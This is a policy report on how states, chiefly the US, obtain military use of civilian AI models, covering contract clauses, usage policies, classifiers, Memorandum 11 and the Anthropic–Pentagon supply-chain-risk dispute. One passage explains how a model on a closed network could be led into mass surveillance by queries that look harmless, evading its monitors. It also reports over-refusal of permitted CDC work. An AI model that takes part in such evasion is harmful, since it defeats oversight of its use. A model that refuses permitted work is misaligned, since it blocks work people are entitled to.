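# How Different States Secure Military Access to Civilian AI Developers

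## What militaries want from AI developers, and how to judge the room to refuse

Armed forces now obtain much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies that built it mainly for civilian customers. The technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The same model that drafts a firm's emails can summarise intercepted messages, plan a supply convoy or help to choose a target. States differ in how they get access, whether by dealing with the developer or by obtaining the technology without its cooperation. A developer's room to refuse varies with the state's approach. This is how far the developer can decline a military customer, or forbid particular uses, without the state compelling or punishing it.

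### Why armed forces depend on civilian developers

State laboratories and specialised arms makers developed much of the technology of twentieth-century war. The private sector leads in AI, as researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out, so the US military has to rely on domestic companies for it. It depends on them most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint assessment with Horowitz, that the United States is one of the biggest buyers of something it did not design, could not reproduce and "cannot easily walk away from".

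Smaller states feel this more strongly. Chatham House (2026), the London think tank, reports that a growing number of countries are looking for AI suppliers they can trust because they fear relying on others for the technology. The war in Ukraine had already turned planners towards commercial technology. Chatham House notes that cheap drones and the satellite internet service Starlink persuaded many of them that a country at war depends on its civilian technology companies as well as its arms industry.

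*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some specialists would rather see armies train their own language models, and also records worries about secrecy and tampering. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) has mostly turned to commercial developers instead. In July 2025 its AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

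Some of what the Pentagon wants from these companies is already available to the public. One US official told a reporter that twenty minutes with a privately paid account at home got through work that took four hours on government systems (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon also wants a supply that nobody can cut off. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told the same reporter that depending on a single model had been a mistake.

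### What "access" can mean

A company that agrees to "work with the military" may be agreeing to any of several things, and each leaves it with a different amount of control.

The lightest form of access is an online service, where the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and soldiers and officials send it requests. The best-known case is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. It offered Google's Gemini first, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

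A military can also install the model on a classified network. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a line of its Claude models for national security customers, this way. The most detailed public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic handed the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and after that it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. But a developer can still run part of a classified system. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that stays in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates.

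Militaries also have a practical reason to want a version with fewer restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An intelligence analyst would presumably run into such refusals far more often. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" in a proposed contract clause, according to documents obtained by Biddle (2026) and reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

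Access can also include a developer's staff. OpenAI agreed to place security-cleared engineers with the government, where they adapt the system to military work. These engineers are also one of the few ways for a company to learn how the military uses its product, which is why OpenAI counts them as a safeguard. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers released to Biddle that point to close collaboration between AI companies and the Pentagon.

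Finally, militaries want computing power and data. Microsoft supplies Israel's defence ministry with services including cloud storage and translation, so a company may hold an army's files without having trained a model for it. A state may also want the records a company keeps on its civilian users.

Militaries need none of these arrangements to use open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it without the developer's help. A licence may still rule out military use, but the developer has no practical way to detect a breach.

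### Where a limit on use can sit

A developer that wants to rule something out has three places to put the limit.

The first is the model's training. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model keeps that tendency wherever it is deployed, including on a closed network. But its response depends only on the text it receives, so it cannot check who is asking or what happens to the answer.

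The next safeguard is monitoring software. Programs called classifiers scan requests and answers as they happen and can block some of them. Their usefulness depends on who sees the results. Monitoring on Anthropic's commercial service can intervene. The district court in California found that the monitor on Claude Gov could not intervene and only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

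The remaining place to refuse is the contract, usually through a usage policy, which lists what a developer's model may not be used for. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed much that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court described that policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

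A contract term can do little by itself. Suppose a developer licenses a model to an army under a usage policy that forbids tracking the country's own citizens, and the army installs the model on a closed network. An analyst uploads a month of citizens' phone location records and asks which phones visited the same two addresses on the same nights. The model receives only a table of numbers and a question about matches, much like one a delivery firm might ask, so it answers. No alert leaves the network, so the developer doesn't know the contract has been broken. It can't use its right to terminate until someone tells it, and even then the copy on the army's servers keeps working until the army deletes it.

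The clause is still worth having. It gives military lawyers something to apply, and it gives a whistleblower a rule to point to.

In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing records of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the services concerned. He acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not access, because it does not read its customers' files. Microsoft could act on the report only because the services ran on its own machines.

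OpenAI uses the same logic to argue that its cloud design protects its limits better than Anthropic's reliance on a usage policy did. That seems right for detecting misuse, but only when the misuse shows in the text. A classifier might well miss the phone records in the example too.

### The six questions

Six questions bring out most of what matters about a developer's position in a given country.

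1. Is consent needed? Look for routes to the model that skip the developer: published weights, a reseller, a contractor that already holds a licence. Claude first reached US defence agencies through a partnership with Palantir, a defence software company, as *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recounts. A strong answer is that no military user gets the model until the developer has signed, and that resellers need its permission for each kind of customer. Open weights are about the weakest answer there is.

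2. What draws the developer in? Money is the obvious attraction, but states have others to offer. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to offer willing companies shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better protection for their data centres. A company with large civilian revenues can do without all that. One whose main customer, investor or source of computing power is the state can refuse on paper, and probably won't.

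3. What may it forbid? The thing to find is the wording on use. An "any lawful use" clause lets the military use a model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause is only as strict as the law behind it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026), noted that no US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. A strong answer names the forbidden uses and keeps them forbidden if the law later loosens.

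4. Can it stop the service later? This is half a legal question and half a question of whose machines the model runs on. Microsoft could switch off a subscription, while Anthropic could not have switched off Claude Gov. Militaries have a serious reason to want the second arrangement, since a supplier that can withdraw a tool in mid-operation has some say over the operation. Trump's memorandum told agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Even under that rule a developer keeps one lever. A deployed Claude model is static, and improving on it means supplying a new one, so a company can decline to provide the next version. In a field that moves this fast, the old copy loses value quickly.

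5. Can the law compel it? Many states have powers of requisition, meaning powers to take or direct private goods and services, usually for compensation. The American counterpart is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the government can put its orders ahead of a company's other customers. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Check whether such a law reaches software at all, and whether it could force a company to change a product as well as deliver one. It also matters who signs the order. The developer's position is strong where no such power covers its product, or where a court must approve the order first. It is weak where an official can issue one alone and the company has to comply before it can object.

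6. What does refusal cost, and who reviews that? Any customer may take its business elsewhere, so losing the contract is the ordinary price. The worrying cases are penalties that reach further. When Anthropic would not drop its last two limits, the Pentagon made a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which shuts it out of the procurements concerned. It did so under two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results, one striking down a designation in August 2026 and the other upholding its counterpart in September, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association. The strong answer is a cost that ends with the lost contract, and an independent court that examines the evidence quickly. The August judgment came almost six months after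 the designation, which is a long time for a company whose other customers are watching.

The answers have to be read together. A long list of forbidden uses (question 3) means little if the developer can't detect or stop those uses (question 4). An informal threat to a company's other business may matter more than a harsh statute.

### Common misreadings

Judging a developer's room to refuse requires looking at what governments do as well as what the law allows. A government may hold a power for decades without ever using it on a software company, or it may act beyond its legal authority. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the district court later found that the statute gave him no authority to do this. Someone who had read only the statute in February 2026 would have underestimated the possible consequences of refusing.

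Company denials also need careful reading. Microsoft (2025) reported in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of the Israeli ministry breaking its terms of service, but four months later it was disabling services. The May statement was probably sincere, but in it Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It remains unclear whether OpenAI's signed contract included the "minimal refusal rates" wording. OpenAI maintains that it rejected the wording and that the text Biddle obtained was a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

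A company that has not publicly refused a military request may have refused one without the public knowing. If OpenAI's account is right, it turned down a clause in private, and the public learned of this only because journalists sued for the documents. Microsoft mentioned in passing that it had denied some Israeli requests for emergency help after October 2023. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but this does not show that the rest of the industry was content. Warren asked the Pentagon whether talks with any other companies had failed before it announced agreements with eight suppliers in May 2026. Until someone answers that kind of question, the number of public refusals is only a minimum for the total.

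### The four systems

The United States buys access through contracts, and has recently backed them with penalties for companies that refuse. China's policy of military-civil fusion joins civilian and military research, industry and procurement, bringing private AI companies into the army's supply chain. Israel draws on foreign cloud providers and on reservists who move between the army and its start-ups. European states combine common rules and funding for dual-use technology with each government's own powers.

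## United States: what the contracts require

The Pentagon normally gets AI models through contracts. How much of a developer's usage policy still applies after the sale depends on who signed the contract and what type of agreement it is.

### How the Pentagon buys AI

The US military ordinarily gains access to civilian AI through contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchases. Officials buying commercial software under it are supposed to accept the supplier's customary public licence, so far as that licence fits federal law and the government's needs. Usage policies entered military contracts through these licences, and a buyer who wanted different terms had to ask for them.

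Congress also lets the Pentagon sign "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most of that rulebook. The Pentagon uses them mainly for research and prototypes, often with companies that have never sold to the military and don't want its paperwork. Almost all their terms are negotiable, including who may end the agreement and on what grounds. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can usually move to production without a new competition. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 awards took this form. Each was capped at $200 million, and the Pentagon could spend much less.

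A developer may also never deal with the Pentagon directly, because cloud companies and large defence contractors resell models inside their own services, as Palantir did with Claude. This channel is growing. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, described a memo that ordered agencies to find uses for Palantir's software without giving the justifications that no-bid work requires. When a model is resold, its developer's limits reach the military only if the reseller passes them on. Pentagon officials know that they also lose information through resale. In October 2026 they issued guidance warning that contracting staff would learn more about a model from suppliers close to its original developer (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

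The first of the six questions is whether the Pentagon needs the developer's consent. For a closed model it does, at least once, but a single agreement can lead to use by many agencies. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to share the AI they adapt across the whole national security enterprise where possible. A developer that wants to approve each military customer has to write that into the contract. OpenAI appears to have done something similar, since it says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement. The memorandum also covers open-source technology, which agencies can use without the developer signing anything.

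Money is only part of what attracts developers (question 2), since a $200 million ceiling is small for companies with billions in civilian revenue. The Pentagon can also offer a very large number of users. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon, now styled the Department of War (2026), promised to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. It also said it would decide which AI projects got further funding mostly on figures for usage and mission impact, which gives suppliers a reason to join the portal early and make their products easy to use.

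Fear of the consequences of refusing also pushes companies to accept military terms. By the time Google signed for classified work in April 2026, the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Google could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand, but Google's leadership went ahead.

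### The "any lawful use" clause

Hegseth's January memorandum was one of three that the Pentagon issued on the same day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert to contractors, treats the three as a single programme. Under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

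The phrase "through which" extends the clause to the reseller's contract as well as the developer's. A company that sells only to Palantir or a cloud firm would face the clause indirectly, as a condition its customer has to satisfy.

The 180-day period ended on 8 July 2026, but no standard clause for the whole Pentagon appears to have been published by early December. The wording instead entered contracts through individual negotiations, starting with the companies that supply classified networks. These negotiations give developers some room to trade one phrase for another, but they also leave outsiders unable to look up what the standard is.

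A fair argument for the clause is that a commander who relies on a model can't stop to ask whether its supplier approves of a lawful order, and that a military plan shouldn't depend on a usage policy the supplier can rewrite. Elected officials are also accountable for military decisions in a way that company executives aren't.

The word "lawful" is a problem because much of what restrains American military AI is Pentagon policy, which officials can rewrite without asking Congress. In the same memorandum, Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not imposed by statute, including some on testing and certification. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A developer that accepts "any lawful use" is therefore accepting whatever the rules later become, as first interpreted by the customer's own lawyers.

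### What OpenAI, Google and the others accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified systems on 27 February 2026, within hours of Anthropic's designation, and published parts of the text the next day. The agreement lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it still protected three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

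The contract's wording on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's red line. It rules out independent direction of autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it doesn't apply where no rule requires human control. The sentence on high-stakes decisions is limited in the same way. These clauses add no restrictions beyond the government's own rules, but they do benefit OpenAI, because breaking those rules also breaches its agreement.

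OpenAI says the government cannot loosen the contract by loosening its own rules, because the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stand today. A critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) answered that nothing in the released text would prevent those policies from changing. The text seems to support the critic. The only rule it cites with a date is the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update. The date appears in the sentence about testing but not in the one about human control. OpenAI may have secured a commitment to today's rules in a part of the contract it has not released.

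OpenAI obtained stronger limits on surveillance than the law provides. US agencies can buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system. Legal experts told Nolan that this is currently lawful and could amount in practice to mass surveillance. OpenAI's original wording tied the use of private information to existing authorities, so it did not rule out the practice. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about domestic surveillance "misleading at best". According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original wording left legitimate questions unanswered.

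Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on 2 March the company announced new text. It prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal data.

The new text opens with "consistent with applicable laws". If that meant the text forbids only what the law already forbids, the words about purchased data would have no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. The more serious gaps come from "intentionally" and "deliberate", which leave room for information about Americans that turns up during some other task. The text does not protect non-Americans outside the United States. The exclusion of the NSA rests on something the Pentagon "affirmed" and does not appear in the two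 paragraphs that OpenAI quoted. According to The Intercept (2026), the week's shifting statements had raised more questions than they settled.

OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Two months later Google accepted less.

Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It describes mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, as things the system is "not intended for" and "should not be used for". Experts told Nolan that these phrases put no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported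 that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, read the two agreements for Nolan. OpenAI's seemed to him to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had released a smaller part of its contract than Google had, so other parts might undercut its assurances.

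Other companies accepted similar terms with less publicity. Annett and Giordano (2026) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon was already planning in January 2026 to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Nolan also lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The eight agreements the Pentagon announced in May cover its classified networks.

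| | Permitted use | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of safety filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Forbids deliberate monitoring, including with purchased data | Forbids what existing rules forbid; cloud deployment only | OpenAI |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" it | "Should not be used for" them without human oversight | Google adjusts them on request |
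| xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Reportedly similar | Wording not public | Wording not public | Wording not public |

An analyst might buy a broker's location data and ask a model which Americans attended a series of protests. If the purchase is lawful, "any lawful use" covers the request. OpenAI's March wording forbids it, and a classifier on OpenAI's own servers might catch it. Under Google's wording, the model "should not be used for" this, but the wording sets no consequence if it is. If a filter blocks the request, the government can ask Google to change the filter.

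OpenAI relies less on its weapons clause than on where the model runs. The company says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, and its deal covers only the cloud. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposes Google's agreement similarly told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run inside a drone. But the researcher worried that the terms companies accept for these models will be hard to tighten when better ones arrive. Cloud deployment also does little to prevent the model's use in earlier steps, such as drawing up a list of targets, where a few seconds' delay doesn't matter.

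### Memorandum 11

By June 2026 the Pentagon had contracts with most of the large AI developers. Trump then instructed every national security agency to adopt the Pentagon's bargaining position.

Under Trump's rule, no company may be able to disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system in military use. Because the rule covers the ability to do these things, a supplier's promise never to use its off switch may not be enough. It is also unclear whether government approval creates an exception for all three. In the memorandum, the phrase about knowledge and approval follows "materially modify" and might apply only to that. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies it to disabling and degrading as well, which is the more natural policy.

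This may conflict with OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says that it runs the safety software and can update its classifiers, so it can make the system refuse requests it previously answered. Agencies could consider that degrading the system, or they could decide that they approved such updates when they signed. Nothing public settles the question, and the main technical protection in the most restrictive of the 2026 agreements depends on the answer.

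Trump's provision on ending contracts applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The government could already end nearly any contract for its own convenience, paying for the work done so far, or terminate for default when a supplier breaks the terms, which is worse for the supplier. The memorandum now orders agency heads to use these powers as far as the law permits. The order also covers subcontracts, so it can affect a defence contractor whose product contains an offending company's model.

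On a plain reading, a single refusal would not count as a repeated pattern, but a company that turns down the same clause from four agencies might be at greater risk. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the memorandum as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not define a pattern or give companies a procedure for contesting the finding, and it ends with the usual statement that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

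An agency that still needs a company the government has declared unfit can grant a waiver and keep using its model for up to a year. Possible grounds include operational need, testing, and sharing threat intelligence. The head of the agency must personally report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

Trump also told agencies to bring in advanced models quickly from multiple vendors. In his memorandum he blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", a view the Pentagon had reached before he signed it. When Google's deal became public, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, named avoiding dependence on one supplier as a priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. In January Hegseth had also ordered program managers to insist on modular designs, so that a third party can replace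 a component without the main contractor's help. The more substitutes the Pentagon has, the less any one company's refusal hurts it. The policy is less consistent for the software layer above the models, where the Pentagon is steering agencies towards Palantir's products without competition.

Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the parts on accountability. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the memorandum and an executive order of 2 June as signs of a more cautious, custodial approach. Crowell & Moring saw an attempt to compel companies to follow administration policy. For suppliers, Crowell & Moring's reading fits the text best, because the provisions that compel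 companies are the ones that carry penalties.

Most of the detail was to come later. Officials had until 3 September (90 days) to produce a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for computing capacity, and until 3 October (120 days) to produce new procurement processes, a strategy for managing AI risk and standard testing methods. Crowell & Moring had expected the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, but by early December none of the follow-up rules for suppliers appears to have been published. Some of the work may have been done without being made public, since the annex is classified and the testing methods were to be published only "where appropriate".

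The Pentagon did publish something narrower in October. Its acquisition policy office issued templates for putting "unbiased AI" requirements into contracts, which Harper describes as based on a July 2025 executive order and later guidance from the White House budget office. Pentagon units may adapt the wording to each purchase. So a developer negotiating now knows it can lose every national security contract over a "pattern of conduct", but no published rule defines what counts as a pattern.

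### What a supplier can still forbid, and when it can leave

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies and runs catalogues that military buyers can also use, has published more of its contract wording than the Pentagon has. Its March 2026 draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, contains a full "any lawful use" clause. Under the draft, the government may use the system for any lawful purpose, and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The supplier does not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) explains that the licence is irrevocable for the length of the contract.

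Suppose a company sells a chatbot on these terms, and its usage policy forbids compiling profiles of journalists. An official makes a lawful request for one, built from public sources. The usage policy has no force here because it is a discretionary policy. If the company uses a filter to block such requests, it is in breach. If the model itself declines because of its training, the company can point to the sentence about retraining, but the official can reply that the system still "must not refuse". The draft does not settle this dispute, though the company has the better argument. The most dependable limit is therefore one that the developer trained into the model before the sale.

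If the company learns about the profiles and wants to leave, it can't withdraw the licence during the term. It can complain, but the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a supplier to keep performing during a dispute. The company can decline to renew when the term ends, and it can decline to offer its next model.

GSA substantially revised its AI contract clause after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, covers only AI that the government is buying, not tools a contractor uses internally. When the government terminates for cause, the clause caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Suppliers must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails. Industry won fewer concessions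 on control. The final clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government may now suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

Pentagon agreements can be more favorable to the developer than this, because the parties can negotiate the exit terms of an "other transaction" agreement. OpenAI says that it could terminate if the government broke the contract, "as with any contract". Ordinary federal contracts don't quite work that way, and OpenAI has not published the term it would rely on. Even if a developer had a clear right to leave, Memorandum 11 would push the Pentagon to insist on notice and a period of continued service, since a supplier that could leave without notice could prevent use of its system.

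Complaining outside the executive branch has also become harder. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House at once about any request from Congress concerning their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, they must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A developer that believes the Pentagon has broken a limit could once have quietly told a congressional committee that asked, but now the White House would hear of the request first.

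A company also has less leverage than it used to when it refuses to supply its next model. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he made that a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A company that withholds an upgrade doesn't meet this criterion, and the Pentagon has several other suppliers to turn to.

Developers keep the most freedom over which projects they join. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The Pentagon still signed the classified agreement with Google two months later.

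## United States: what happened when Anthropic refused

Two of the six questions remain for the United States: whether the law can compel a developer, and what consequences a developer faces for refusing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon provides the fullest public answer to both. Two federal courts reviewed events from the same few weeks of early 2026 and reached opposite results.

### From good standing to an ultimatum

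US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and gained access to Claude Gov in March 2025. For most of that time Anthropic was a supplier in good standing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The two-year Pentagon agreement followed in July 2025, and in August Anthropic agreed with GSA to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The company's limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans applied throughout. The Pentagon's files contain no supply chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026.

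The dispute started in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to replace every restriction with the words "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael. He argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. Better models could resolve the weapons objection, but the surveillance objection would stand until Congress changed the law. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

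Two episodes from these months later became evidence against Anthropic. At a meeting on 4 December 2025, the company raised the possibility of exceptions to its limits. Michael said officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one, and he later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the appeal ruling, links this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Those reports named Palantir as the contractor. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it imposed any penalty, that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

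On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to take the service without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that the country can't do without it.

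Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The bans and the designations

President Trump posted an order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

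A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post, along with the ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would prevent a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. In the same post, Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed within hours. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models too.

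The paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, the first working day after the posts, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that its contract terms amounted to a veto, and that it had turned hostile in the press. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination behind one of the designations until 19 March. By then the Pentagon's chief information officer had given units 180 days to remove the company's products.

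Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and one designation until she could decide the case. On 8 April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that this left contractors unable to use Claude on defence contracts. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic had warned that the principle at stake affected every contractor whose views the government disliked.

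### Could the Defense Production Act have forced Anthropic's hand?

Hegseth chose the designation, so neither court had to rule on his threat to invoke the act. The issue still matters because another official could invoke it.

Under the act, the president can put government orders ahead of others, make a company accept a defence order, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. The government still has to pay for what it gets. The act covers services and defines materials broadly enough to include technical information, so it probably covers hosted AI.

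Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove limits from its product, which neither Trump nor Biden had done. In 2020 Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company had already been preparing to do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a separate part of the act, on gathering information, to make developers report on the training of their largest models.

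Whether the government could do that depends on whether the limit is in the contract or built into the model. Anthropic's two limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, so the government could have ordered the same model on "all lawful uses" terms without asking an engineer to change anything. Its lawyers would argue that the power to make a company accept a contract includes the power to set the contract's terms. Anthropic would have had a decent reply, because the Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a supplier reject one if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. A usage policy that every national security customer has to accept looks like an established term. However, Commerce wrote those rules and can change them, and Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the Pentagon once, which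 makes them look less established.

Forcing the company to retrain Claude would be much harder. A model without its trained reluctance is a new product, and ordering a company to create one goes well beyond requiring it to fill the government's orders first. The government would probably turn to the allocation power, which the president can use on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. That would turn a power to distribute scarce goods into a power to redesign them, and a court might well refuse to allow it.

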